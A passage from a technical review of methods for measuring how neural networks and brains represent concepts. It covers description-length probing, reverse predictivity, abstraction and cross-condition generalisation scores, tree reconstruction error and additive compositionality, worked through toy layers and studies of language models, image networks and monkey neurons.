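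The receiver does not start with a trained probe, however, so an honest count has to include the cost of obtaining one. The online code does this by sending the labels in blocks. Since neither side has any labels in common at first, the first block of n₁ labels costs n₁ log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, encode another block, and continue to the end. The total is

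L = n₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yⱼ | xⱼ),

where the sum covers every label after the first block, and p comes from the probe trained on all the blocks before the one that contains label j.

As an example, take 1,000 binary labels in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600, and two layers that differ in how fast a probe learns from them:

| Block | Labels already sent | Fast layer: bits per label | Fast layer: total bits | Slow layer: bits per label | Slow layer: total bits |
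|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 labels | 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 labels | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 200 labels | 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 600 labels | 400 | 0.2 | 120 | 0.2 | 120 |
| All 1,000 | | | 330 | | 430 |

The final loss is 0.2 bits per label for both layers, so a comparison of the finished probes would show no difference. The extra 100 bits for the slow layer come entirely from the second and third blocks. Voita and Titov subtract the loss of a fully trained probe from the total and interpret the remainder as the number of bits needed to describe the probe. If the fully trained probe's loss is 0.2 bits on each of the 1,000 labels, or 200 bits in all, the remainder is 130 bits for the fast layer and 230 for the slow one.

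Voita and Titov also tested a variational code, which transmits the probe's weights explicitly and uses fewer bits for weights that need little precision. The two codes gave similar results on ELMo. Real tags always had a much shorter code than random ones, even in the layer of word vectors, where the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3 against 93.7 per cent). The online code for that layer needed 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. When they varied the size and depth of the probe, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in 8 of 10 settings, while description length ranked them correctly in all 10. Description length also showed a clearer difference between trained and random networks. In a separate tagging experiment, the first recurrent layer gave an accuracy of 97.8 per cent after training and 95.7 per cent with random weights, but the codes were 192 and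 294 kilobits long.

Selectivity and description length rank ELMo's layers differently for parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is higher on the second recurrent layer, but the online code for the real tags is shorter on the first, at 96 kilobits against 115. Selectivity is lower when a layer makes words easy to identify, whereas the code is short whenever the tags are easy to learn, however the probe learns them. In Layer A, the labels for sc would have the same expected code length as those for shape, so description length does not distinguish an abstract concept from an arbitrary grouping.

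### Whether a linear probe shows a linear representation

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can succeed even when the concept is not one of the main directions along which the network organises its inputs. Many researchers take a successful probe to mean that it is. Each unit of a random network computes an arbitrary function of the input, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth function. Training a linear probe fits these weights, so a probe on a wide enough layer will succeed even if the network has learned nothing.

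Their alternative reverses the direction of prediction. Let z be the list of factors that generated the input, such as the positions of objects, and f(x) the layer's representation. A probe predicts z from f(x). Reverse predictivity instead measures how much of the variance in f(x) the best linear prediction from z explains:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − (Wz + μ)‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖².

Here E is the average over inputs, and W and μ are chosen to minimise the error. In Layer B, shape contributes a variance of 4, colour 1, the interaction 1 and the noise 3. Shape and colour together explain 5/9 of the variance, or 56 per cent. If the layer had 94 more coordinates, each with a variance of 1 and unrelated to either concept, the share would drop to 5/103, or about 5 per cent. The probe along the shape axis would still be wrong only 2.3 per cent of the time.

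Two factors can explain variance in at most two dimensions, so the score cannot exceed the share of variance in the layer's two strongest uncorrelated directions. In Layer B these directions contain 7/9 of the variance, so shape and colour explain 5/7 of the maximum. Kutluozen and colleagues report the score as a fraction of this maximum because layers with many active dimensions would otherwise score low automatically. They also measure whether the strongest directions are linear in the factors, and whether a probe transfers to another visual style.

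The first test of the method used a simulation with two known factors. Networks with random weights allowed almost perfect linear decoding of the factors once they had about 100 units, but their reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. Networks of 1,024 units trained to output the factors also allowed perfect decoding, and their reverse R² was 0.78 with ordinary training and 0.99 with a penalty on large weights. Reading a factor from a direction with little variance requires large weights, so the penalty pushes the factors into the directions with the most variance.

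Real image networks fell between these extremes. Linear probes on DINOv3, a transformer trained on images without labels, recovered the positions of four people and two animals in artificial scenes with an average R² of 0.88. Reverse R² was only 0.18, but it was 0.02 for the same network with random weights. In one of the two visual styles, the trained network reached 35 per cent of its ceiling and the random one 5 per cent. When the probes were applied to the other style, the correlation between their predictions and the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one.

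The theorem concerns very wide layers, and DINOv3's 768 dimensions were not enough for random weights to match training. The random network's average R² was 0.33, compared with 0.88 for the trained network. Tuning the penalty on the probe's weights raised the random network's score to 0.66, so an untuned baseline can make training look more important than it is.

A low reverse R² is also easy to overinterpret. The scenes varied in skin colour and facing direction as well as position, but the analysis included only the positions, so any variance due to the other factors lowered the score. Larger DINOv3 models decoded positions better but had a lower reverse R², as expected if they also represent more of everything else. On two simpler image sets, the trained network's reverse R² was even lower than the random network's, partly because the random representations varied in only a few dimensions.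 Kutluozen and colleagues accept that it is reasonable for some of the variance in a general-purpose network to come from factors the researcher didn't list. Their measure shows how prominent the listed factors are, not whether the network represents them well.

### Why a readable concept may go unused

A probe learns its own weights, and the next layer may not have similar ones. Suppose that an output unit after Layer B reads only the first coordinate. A probe can still read colour with 84 per cent accuracy, but changing an image's colour coordinate never changes the output. In Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network, a probe on the random layers made only 2 per cent errors, but the network's own output weights were still random and could not use the same activations systematically. Tenney and colleagues warned that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the network uses it.

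In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) probed 32 openly available language models for syntax and tested how well the models handled specific syntactic constructions. Probe accuracy did not predict performance on the tests. Because the study compares models with each other, it does not prove that any one of them fails to use the syntax a probe can find, but it does rule out using probe accuracy as a stand-in for syntactic ability.

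To test whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change the representation and see what happens to the output. If setting the first coordinate of Layer B to zero destroys the network's shape judgements, the later layers depended on that coordinate. If a network with Layer A still classifies shapes correctly after the same change, the result is harder to interpret, because its later layers may be recovering shape as the product of the other two coordinates.

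## Testing whether a concept keeps the same direction across contexts

A probe can decode shape and the interaction sc equally well from Layer A, so its accuracy cannot show whether the layer encodes shape the same way for red objects as for blue ones. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) introduced two related measures that test this directly, both developed to analyse recordings from neurons.

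### Comparing directions and moving probes

The first measure compares directions. Let d_red be the average representation of the red squares minus that of the red circles, and let d_blue be the same difference for blue objects. The abstraction score for shape is the cosine similarity of the two:

α = d_red · d_blue / (|d_red| |d_blue|).

Bernardi and colleagues' parallelism score is 1 when changing a circle to a square moves the activations in the same direction for both colours, and −1 when the two directions are opposite.

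In Layer A, d_red is (2, 0, 2) and d_blue is (2, 0, −2). Their dot product is 4 − 4 = 0, so the score is 0. In Layer B, the directions are (4, 0, 2) and (4, 0, −2). Their dot product is 16 − 4 = 12 and each has a squared length of 20, so the score is 12/20 = 0.6.

The second measure is cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP). The researcher trains a linear probe on some combinations of concept values and tests it on others, whereas an ordinary probe is trained on every combination.

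In the example layers, the simplest shape probe for red objects points along d_red and puts its boundary halfway between the two red averages. In Layer A, each red average is 1.41 standard deviations from this boundary, but both blue averages lie on it. In Layer B, the distances are 2.24 standard deviations for red and 1.34 for blue.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction score for shape | 0 | 0.6 |
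| Probe error on red objects (used in training) | 7.9% | 1.3% |
| Probe error on blue objects (new to the probe) | 50% | 9.0% |

Colour scores 0 even in Layer B, although an ordinary probe decodes it there with 84 per cent accuracy. A layer can therefore be abstract for one concept and not for another.

The choice of training combinations affects the score. Bernardi and colleagues average CCGP over all possible choices, including some confounded ones. Suppose a researcher trains a colour probe for Layer B on red squares and blue circles. These groups also differ in shape, and more strongly than in colour, so the probe mostly learns shape. It then gives the wrong colour for 91 per cent of blue squares and red circles. Studies with more than four combinations can reduce this confounding by training on several combinations from each class.

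Accuracy well below 50 per cent can also mean that a probe's axis still carries information about the concept, but with the sign reversed. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* found this reversal with a probe trained on hippocampal recordings to tell whether a person's own position on a screen was left or right. The probe was 73 per cent accurate for the position of the prey that the person had chosen, but only 32 per cent accurate for the prey that the person had not chosen.

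### When a high score does not help a probe

The expansion m + s·u + c·v + sc·w makes the score easy to interpret. The shape direction is 2(u + w) for red objects and 2(u − w) for blue ones. If u and w are at right angles, the score becomes

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = |w|² / |u|².

Here ν is the strength of the interaction relative to shape. It is 1 in Layer A and 1/4 in Layer B, which again gives scores of 0 and 0.6.

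Yang and colleagues also derive how often a probe trained on red objects errs on blue ones:

error ≈ Φ(−α |d_blue| / 2σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise along the probe's direction, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For Layer B this is Φ(−1.34), or 9.0 per cent. A higher score lowers the error as long as the separation of the blue averages and the noise stay the same. In a small simulated network, the formula followed the measured error closely throughout training.

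However, the formula assumes that the researcher moves the probe's boundary to the midpoint of the blue averages, which requires knowing those averages. An ordinary CCGP test leaves the boundary where it was, which can make the error much higher. For example, suppose a layer has a single activation that averages s + 2c, again with a noise of 1. The red square and circle average 3 and 1, and the blue ones −1 and −3. The shape direction is the same for both colours, so the score is 1. But the probe trained on red objects has its boundary at 2, so it calls nearly every blue object a circle and errs half the time. Moving the boundary to −2 would reduce the error to 16 per cent.

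This happens because changing the colour also moves the activations along the shape direction. Bernardi and colleagues therefore require the directions of different concepts to be roughly orthogonal for a high score to imply a high CCGP. Orthogonality also appears in the theorem of Uselis and colleagues about generalisation to new combinations.

Bernardi and colleagues give two other reasons for failure. The test averages may be much closer together than the training averages. For example, if the interaction vector w points along u and is half as long, the red averages are three times as far apart as the blue ones, but the directions are parallel, so the score is still 1. Noise can also tilt the probe away from the line between the averages. CCGP takes noise into account, but the abstraction score does not.

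Centring the representations does not change the score, because any constant added to all of them cancels out, but rescaling the coordinates does. Multiplying the first coordinate of Layer A by 10 raises its score from 0 to 0.98. Whitening individual images lowers Layer B's score from 0.6 to 0.23, and whitening the four averages lowers it to 0. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states how the coordinates were scaled.

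### Context and value in monkey neurons

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses earned a reward for only two of the images. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct response to every image switched without warning. After encountering the new rules on one or more images, the monkeys performed above chance on images they had not yet seen since the switch, so they seemed to infer that the whole context had changed.

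Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways. Context, reward value and action are three of these groupings, and most of the others have no obvious meaning. To find the CCGP an arbitrary code would have, the researchers moved the average responses for the eight conditions to random positions while keeping the overall spread and the shape of the noise.

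Just before an image appeared, linear probes could decode most of the 35 groupings from each of the three brain areas, but few groupings had a CCGP above chance. Context and the previous trial's reward value had above-chance CCGP in all three areas. The previous action had above-chance CCGP in both prefrontal areas but not in the hippocampus, although probes could decode it there too. The two measures differed most clearly after the image appeared, when an ordinary probe decoded context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90 per cent accuracy, while CCGP for context was at chance.

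On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, CCGP for context fell by 0.107 in the hippocampus and by 0.065 to 0.069 in the prefrontal areas. Ordinary probe accuracy fell by an average of 0.05 to 0.07, close to the drop in CCGP in the prefrontal areas. This fall was not statistically significant, but the estimates were about three times as uncertain as those for CCGP, so the data don't show that ordinary accuracy was unaffected. They therefore don't establish that behaviour depends on the format of the information and not on its presence. The eight conditions were familiar to the monkeys and new only to the probe.

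A perfectly abstract code limits what a linear probe can read. If Layer B lost its third coordinate, its score for shape would rise to 1, but no linear probe could reliably read sc. To measure how well linear probes could read different groupings, Bernardi and colleagues averaged ordinary probe accuracy over all 35 groupings. The average was 0.70 to 0.75 before the image and 0.88 to 0.89 after it, higher than in simulated codes that had the same CCGP for the three main variables but no interactions. The neurons' code therefore had some abstraction and substantial interaction components. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (2022) draws a similar contrast between parallel codes and codes that merely have few dimensions. Codes of the second kind transfer to some extent but leave less information to read.

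Bernardi and colleagues found the same mixture in an artificial network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The network learned to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. In the second hidden layer, linear probes decoded almost perfectly which side a digit fell on, for all 35 ways of splitting the eight digits into two equal groups. Only the two trained splits had a CCGP significantly above that of random arrangements. Unlike probe accuracy, the parallelism score and CCGP could therefore be used to identify the concepts that training had organised.

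### How training changes the score

That network had to output the two concepts separately. Yang and colleagues ask more generally how high the score should be, given the data and the task. They study a linear network with one hidden layer, so they can calculate the score exactly.

The theory covers two concepts with two values each, with equal numbers of examples for all four combinations. It assumes that the vectors m, u, v and w are at right angles to each other in both the inputs and the targets, which are the outputs the network should produce. Training proceeds in very small steps, and the output weights are always the best ones for the current hidden layer under a penalty on large weights.

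The inputs and the targets each have their own ratio of interaction to shape, ν_x and ν_y. If the network has to output the pair (s, c), the targets contain no interaction and ν_y is 0. If it also has to output 0.3·sc, ν_y is 0.09. At the end of training, the hidden layer's ratio is the geometric mean of the two:

ν_end = √(ν_x ν_y).

Suppose the inputs have an abstraction score of 0.2 and the targets a score of 0.9. Then ν_x is 0.667 and ν_y is 0.053, so ν_end is 0.187 and the hidden layer's score is 0.68. If either the inputs or the targets have no interaction, the final score is 1. For ordinary labels, this agrees with an earlier proof by Wang, Johnston and Fusi, which covers any number of concepts. Predicting the next word is different because the word that follows is partly random and the targets may contain a substantial interaction.

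The score can exceed its final value during training. While the components of the hidden layer are small, each grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on the product of its strengths in the inputs and the targets. If this product is larger for shape than for the interaction, shape grows faster at first. Its growth then slows, and the interaction catches up. Smaller initial weights leave more time for exponential growth, so shape's lead becomes larger and the score peaks closer to 1. With very small initial weights, the score can stay near 1 for a long time, so a high score at the end of an ordinary training run may be temporary.

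This prediction depends on the assumption about the output weights. Yang and colleagues compared training under this assumption with ordinary training, in which both sets of weights learn at the same speed. The score peaked early under the assumption, and the two versions became similar only later. They conclude that the assumption is a poor model of the earliest stage of training. However, the score also rose and fell in a small convolutional network trained in the usual way, before levelling off well below 1.

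### How the score changes with depth

For a network with L hidden layers, Yang and colleagues also assume that every layer amplifies a given component by the same factor. After training, the ratio at layer ℓ is then

ν_ℓ = ν_x^(1 − ℓ/(L+1)) · ν_y^(ℓ/(L+1)).

Each layer multiplies the ratio by the same amount, so the score moves step by step from that of the inputs towards that of the targets. With an input score of 0.2, a target score of 0.9 and four hidden layers, the scores are:

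| Inputs | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The last hidden layer reaches 0.84, compared with 0.68 when there is only one hidden layer. Depth raises the score because the targets are more abstract than the inputs. If the scores of the inputs and targets were swapped, the same formula would give deeper layers lower scores. A wide linear layer with random weights has about the same score as its inputs, so a high score in an early layer might have little to do with training.

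Yang and colleagues tested these predictions on small ResNets, convolutional networks with shortcuts around each block of layers. Each image showed a red or blue cube or sphere, and the floor colour, wall colour, object size and object orientation varied freely. The targets contained a known amount of interaction. Across 20 seeds, the highest score during training was lower when the initial weights were larger. The final score rose as the networks went from two blocks to eight, and from the early to the late blocks of the deepest network. These results match the predicted directions, although the depth formula leaves out the networks' non-linear functions.

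When Yang and colleagues gave DINOv3 the same images, its score for shape also rose with depth. This is weaker support for the formula because the score of DINOv3's training targets is unknown, leaving no specific value to compare with.

The third test used public recordings from two visual areas in macaques, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which comes later in visual processing. The two concepts were whether an object is natural or artificial and whether it has limbs, counting table legs. Boats, tables, fruits and animals covered the four combinations. The IT data had more recording sites, so the analysis repeatedly drew 88 of them to match V4. The score was 0.68 higher in IT for both concepts.

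When a probe for limbs was trained on natural objects and tested on artificial ones, or the reverse, its accuracy was 60 per cent in IT and 37 per cent in V4. A probe for naturalness, transferred between objects with and without limbs, reached 66 and 39 per cent. Transfer was much better in IT than in V4 but still modest, and the V4 probes did worse than guessing. Each combination of limbs and naturalness also had only one kind of object, so the scores may reflect other differences between tables and boats, or between animals and fruits, rather than limbs or naturalness in general.

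### What a non-linear function does to the score

A layer's score can drop between its weighted sums and its activations. For example, two units might compute s + c and s − c, where s encodes shape and c encodes colour. Their weighted sums have the same shape direction, (2, 2), for red and blue objects, so the score is 1. The activation function then sets negative values to zero, so the first unit responds only to the red square and the second only to the blue square. The shape direction is now (2, 0) for red objects and (0, 2) for blue ones, so the score is 0.

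Yang and colleagues prove a general attenuation law for very wide layers whose weighted sums follow a normal distribution across units:

α_after = A · α_before, with A between 0 and 1.

The proof covers erf, which is an S-shaped function; ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero; and a version of ReLU that shrinks negative values instead. Applying any of these functions can lower a positive score but cannot raise it. For a very wide, noise-free layer whose units compute random mixtures of shape and colour in equal strength, the formula gives a score of 1 before ReLU and 0.47 after it. The score can still grow with depth, because the next layer's learned weights can strengthen shape relative to the interaction.

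During training, networks with erf behave much like linear ones, but the score in ReLU networks depends less on the targets and more on the inputs. In a linear network, targets with no interaction always lead to a score of 1. In a ReLU network where shape and colour are equally strong, the score for the weighted sums reaches 1 only if the interaction in the inputs is no stronger than shape. As the interaction becomes far stronger than shape, the score approaches −1.

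To test the attenuation law in large transformers, Yang and colleagues temporarily removed the non-linear function GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, from the block just before the reading point. In DINOv3, the score for shape rose or stayed the same in every layer. They then tested the language model Gemma 4 E2B on 18 bilingual concepts, such as English versus Spanish, using 80 pairs of translated words for each. They scored each concept by the average cosine similarity between the word pairs' difference vectors. Removing GELU from the last block raised the score for all 18 concepts, and the average rose from 0.207 to 0.242.

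Probes benefited much less. Probes trained on 40 word pairs and tested on the other 40 became more accurate or stayed the same for 17 of the 18 concepts, but average accuracy rose only from 94.4 to 95.3 per cent. Each concept had 80 test words, so the gain is about 13 more correct answers out of 1,440. Yang and colleagues used the same split into training and test pairs for every concept, so it is unclear how stable this small gain is.

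An average score of 0.2 is compatible with 94 per cent accuracy because the score compares single word pairs, and the difference between the two words in a pair includes much that has nothing to do with language. A probe trained on 40 pairs can average much of this out. If all the difference vectors had the same length, the average of 40 of them would have a cosine similarity of about 0.43 with a new one, about twice the score for single pairs. Scores from single pairs are therefore not comparable with scores from averages over many images.

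### Combining four geometric properties

Since separation, noise and the angles between concepts also affect transfer, a single cosine can't be expected to predict generalisation by itself. A theory by Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung, published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026, combines four geometric properties into one formula. John (2026), in *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations*, describes them as follows:

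- Neural-latent correlation is how closely the activity follows the meaningful variables behind the inputs.
- Neural dimension is the number of independent directions that the activity spans.
- Signal-signal factorisation is the extent to which different variables, such as shape and size, use separate directions.
- Signal-noise factorisation is the extent to which those variables are separate from noise and irrelevant variation.

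The imaginary layer with the single activation s + 2c shows why the third property matters. Its abstraction score for shape is perfect, but the probe fails because shape and colour share a direction.

Improving one of the four properties can also worsen another. Adding dimensions, for example, may weaken the correlation with the meaningful variables, so two different codes may generalise equally well. According to the theory, a compressed code that keeps only the most informative features works best when examples are scarce, but a code with more dimensions and better separated variables becomes preferable as examples accumulate. John reports that the formula predicted generalisation in two types of artificial network and in recordings from rats and monkeys, and that the networks and the rat recordings showed the expected changes during learning.

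## Testing whether a whole can be rebuilt from its parts

The abstraction score compares a concept's directions in two contexts and ignores how far the activations move. A stricter test is whether a fixed rule can compute the layer's vector for a red square from one vector for "red" and another for "square". Andreas, in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, states this condition as a structure-preserving map, or homomorphism. If an input x has parts a and b, and f gives the representation, then f is compositional when

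f(x) = f(a) * f(b),

where * is a fixed operation on vectors. Logarithms are a familiar example. Since log(ab) = log a + log b, multiplying two numbers corresponds to adding their logarithms.

Applying this equation to a network raises two problems. An image network has no vector for "red" alone, because every red object in a photograph also has a shape. Trained networks also rarely satisfy the equation exactly. Andreas's tree reconstruction error (TRE) addresses both problems by searching for the part vectors that come closest to satisfying the equation and measuring the remaining error.

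### Computing the tree reconstruction error

The researcher first supplies a derivation for each input, a tree showing how the input divides into parts. The tree for a red square has two leaves, "red" and "square". The tree for a red square beside a blue circle has a branch for each object, and each branch has two leaves.

The researcher then chooses a distance δ between vectors and a composition rule *. Each kind of leaf gets one adjustable vector, and the rule combines these vectors up the tree to produce an approximation f̂(d) for each derivation d. An optimiser adjusts the leaf vectors to bring the approximations as close as possible to the layer's actual vectors. TRE is the average distance that remains over the N inputs:

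TRE = (1/N) Σ δ(f(xᵢ), f̂(dᵢ)).

For the average representations in Layer A, with addition as the rule and squared distance as δ, the best vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "square", (−1, 0, 0) for "circle", (0, 1, 0) for "red" and (0, −1, 0) for "blue". Their sum for a red square is (1, 1, 0), but the layer produces (1, 1, 1). The sum leaves out the interaction component, which contributes a squared error of 1 for every combination, so TRE is 1. In Layer B the shape vectors are twice as long, but the interaction is the same, so TRE is again 1.

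TRE also depends on the scale of the activations. Halving every activation in Layer A reduces its TRE to 0.25 without changing the arrangement of the four points. A layer that produces the same non-zero vector for every input has a TRE of 0, although it encodes neither shape nor colour.

Cosine distance removes the effect of vector length, but a layer that barely distinguishes its inputs still gets a low TRE. This happened in one of Andreas's experiments, in which a network saw two images of a concept, such as "digit 8 on a black background", and had to decide whether a third image matched it. TRE was low at the start of training because the representations hardly differed. It then rose and later fell, as did an estimate of how much information the representations kept about the inputs (the correlation was 0.70 across ten training runs). Andreas considers the later fall consistent with the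 network discovering a compositional representation.

### Additive R² and its chance level

Dividing the error by the total variance removes the dependence on scale. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, study sums of one vector per concept value, and additive R² is the share of variance that the best such sum explains:

R²_add = 1 − Σ‖u_z − û_z‖² / Σ‖u_z − ū‖².

Here u_z is the layer's average vector for combination z, û_z is the best sum and ū is the average over all combinations. The total variance is 3 in Layer A and 6 in Layer B, and the best sum leaves 1 unexplained in each. Additive R² is therefore 2/3 (0.67) in Layer A and 5/6 (0.83) in Layer B.

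The fit can be computed from averages, without an optimiser. Trager and colleagues prove that, on a balanced grid, the best vector for "square" is the average over all squares minus the overall average. Subtracting the overall average also makes the answer unique. Otherwise, one could add any vector to both shape vectors and subtract it from both colour vectors without changing any of the sums.

Representations are exact sums of concept vectors only if changing one concept shifts the representation by the same vector in every context. An abstraction score of 1 doesn't guarantee this, because the shifts could be parallel but differ in length.

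An additive R² of 0.67 may seem respectable, but Layer A consists of four equidistant points, which would score the same however one assigned the shapes and colours to them. To find the chance level for k concepts with n values each, take one coordinate of the layer and list its values for all nᵏ combinations. After centring, the list can vary in nᵏ − 1 independent ways. A sum of one term per concept can vary in only k(n − 1) of them, because each concept has n terms that must average zero. If the vectors are random and unrelated to the concepts, their variance spreads evenly over all the possible ways, so the sum explains on average

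k(n − 1) / (nᵏ − 1)

of it. For equidistant points this share is exact. Two concepts with two values each give 2/3, so Layer A scores exactly at chance. The chance level falls to 0.18 for two concepts with ten values each and to 0.10 for six two-valued concepts. A high additive R² is therefore much better evidence on a large grid than on a small one.

Rescaling the score so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect fit remains 1 gives Layer A a score of 0 and Layer B a score of 0.5. But Layer B scores higher only because its shape component is stronger, as its interaction is no weaker than Layer A's. Whitening the four averages removes this advantage because it turns Layer B into Layer A.

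A stricter check is to leave one combination out of the fit and predict it from the others. The additive prediction for the blue circle is the blue square plus the red circle minus the red square. In Layer A this gives (−1, −1, −3), but the actual vector is (−1, −1, 1), so the squared error is 16. Guessing the average of the other three vectors would give an error of 5.3. In Layer B the additive prediction also has an error of 16, and the average has an error of 10.7. So although adding the parts explains 83 per cent of Layer B's variance, it predicts the left-out combination less accurately than the average does.

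Trager and colleagues also explain why sums might arise in CLIP. They fit sums of concept vectors to CLIP's vectors for captions such as "a blue bike" and report that the fit is often good. CLIP's probability for a caption depends on the exponential of the dot product of the caption and image vectors, so adding vectors multiplies probabilities. Provided the image vectors span the whole space, the caption vectors are exact sums if and only if the concepts are independent given any image. A photograph of a red bike beside a blue house breaks this independence, because a caption that mentions something red is more likely to mention the bike than the house.

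### Topographic similarity

Topographic similarity is the correlation, across all pairs of inputs, between the distance in meaning and the distance in representation. It does not require fitting part vectors. Andreas credits it to Brighton and Kirby, who worked on the evolution of language. For the example layers, the distance in meaning is the number of concepts that differ, so a red square is at distance 1 from a blue square and 2 from a blue circle.

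In Layer A, all distances between representations are equal, so the correlation is undefined. In Layer B, pairs that differ only in colour are 2.83 apart, all other pairs are 4.47 apart, and the correlation is 0.5.

| | Layer A | Layer A, all activations halved | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRE, with addition and squared distance | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Additive R² | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Topographic similarity | undefined | undefined | 0.5 |

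Unlike additive R², topographic similarity averages zero for random vectors, but it can fall below 1 even for a perfectly additive layer. If Layer B had no interaction component, changing the shape would still move the activations twice as far as changing the colour. Both changes count as the same distance in meaning, so the rank correlation would be only 0.87.

Andreas proves that, under certain conditions on the distance, a low TRE means that representations can't be much further apart than their derivations. But inputs with very different derivations may still have the same representation. For example, a network might represent arithmetic expressions by their results, so that 2 + 6 and 4 × 2 have the same vector.

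### What the composition rule assumes

All the scores so far depend on the assumption that parts combine by addition. Suppose the rule instead adds the first two coordinates of the part vectors and multiplies the third. In Layer A, "square" can then be (1, 0, 1) and "red" (0, 1, 1), which combine to give exactly (1, 1, 1). With similar vectors for the other parts, TRE falls to 0 in both layers. This happens because four points on a two-by-two grid can always be written as a sum plus an interaction, and a rule that can both add and multiply can reproduce any such arrangement.

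Andreas proves that some rule always gives a TRE of 0 if every input has its own derivation, because an unrestricted rule can store the vector for every whole. A high TRE is therefore evidence only against the rule that the researcher chose. Addition, for example, ignores order and grouping, so it gives the same result for a green square beside a blue triangle as for a green triangle beside a blue square. In experiments on generalisation in networks that send each other messages, Andreas therefore used Aθ + Bθ′, which applies different matrices, A and B, to the first and second parts.

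Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, tested how much such assumptions affect the usual measures. They call a code trivially compositional if the meaning of a whole is just the overlap of the meanings of its parts. For example, a blue circle is anything that is both blue and a circle. Much of language doesn't work this way, because a word's meaning can depend on the word it describes. "Good" means different things in "good cook" and "good climber".

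Korbak and colleagues built nine codes by hand for naming coloured shapes, most of them with 25 colours and 25 shapes, and scored them with seven measures. In the trivial code, one letter names the colour and another the shape. Two codes assign messages at random, and the other six are non-trivial. For example, one expresses "circle" as "not box", and another numbers the colours and shapes and sends their difference and their sum. Most measures gave high scores to the trivial code and low scores to both the random codes and most of the non-trivial ones. Only TRE with a linear rule gave high scores to all six non-trivial codes.

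The code based on differences and sums shows why. Changing only the shape changes both letters, so the code scores low on topographic similarity. For TRE, Korbak and colleagues measured distance by the probability the approximation gives to the correct letters. Let p be the colour's number and q the shape's. The colour can contribute 2tp − t² to the score of each candidate difference t, and the shape can contribute −2tq. The total is highest when t = p − q, so adding one contribution per part is enough to pick the correct letter.

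They also replaced the linear rule with a small neural network of 50 hidden units, and TRE became low even for the random codes. A rule can therefore be too flexible without being a lookup table. Testing the rule on a random code with the same number of combinations can help detect this.

### Phrases in language models

These measures can be tested on language, because people can judge whether a phrase means what its parts suggest. Andreas approximated the vector for each two-word noun phrase by a sum of vectors for its words, then compared the errors with human ratings of how compositional the phrases were. The correlation was −0.34, so people tended to rate phrases with larger errors as less compositional. "Application form" and "polo shirt" had some of the smallest errors, and "lip service" and "nest egg" some of the largest.

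Liu and Neubig, in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, applied the idea to four early transformers, BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2. They used 823,000 English phrases, each split into two grammatical parts, and read the vectors from the last layer. They took the vectors for the parts from the model itself, whereas Andreas fitted them. They then tested which rule best predicted a phrase's vector from the vectors of its parts. The rules included addition, copying one part's vector, a weighted sum with or without a constant, and a small neural network.

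The weighted sum plus a constant worked best in most cases. It usually gave the right-hand part more weight. In BERT the weights were 12 and 20, so the predicted vector for "green eggs and ham" was 12 times the vector for "green eggs" plus 20 times the vector for "and ham" plus the constant.

The raw cosine similarities were very high, partly because all the vectors in these models point in similar directions. Liu and Neubig therefore also compared each prediction with the vector of a random phrase. The same rule still performed best in most cases.

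Averaging may also explain part of the success. In half of the tests, a phrase's vector was the average of its tokens' vectors. If the tokens' vectors did not change with context, this average would automatically be a weighted sum of the averages for the phrase's two parts. Longer phrases were easier to predict when the vectors were averages, but there was no consistent trend with length when the vector came from a single token.

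To compare the models with people, Liu and Neubig matched idioms with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical form and similar frequency. Three people rated 1,001 phrases. The correlation between their ratings and the models' scores was at most 0.19, and close to zero for most models. When the raters thought one part contributed more to the meaning, the model's vector for the phrase was closer to that part only 44 to 53 per cent of the time, about what guessing would achieve. RoBERTa's vector for "noble gas", for example, was closer to "noble" than to "gas". In pairs of an idiom and an ordinary phrase, the best model identified the idiom about 60 per cent of the time.

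Liu and Neubig conclude that the models may not properly distinguish idioms from ordinary phrases. But they test only the last layer and one kind of rule, and a model might encode that "gravy train" is an idiom in a direction that has little effect on the cosine. Their results do show that a phrase's vector can be predictable from its parts without that predictability matching human judgements of meaning.

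### Binding words to positions

A sum of word vectors cannot distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, test a composition rule that can. It uses tensor product representations, which Smolensky introduced in 1987. Each word or letter, called a filler, has a vector f, and each position, called a role, has a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r is the table of all products between a coordinate of f and a coordinate of r. The representation of the whole is

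W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

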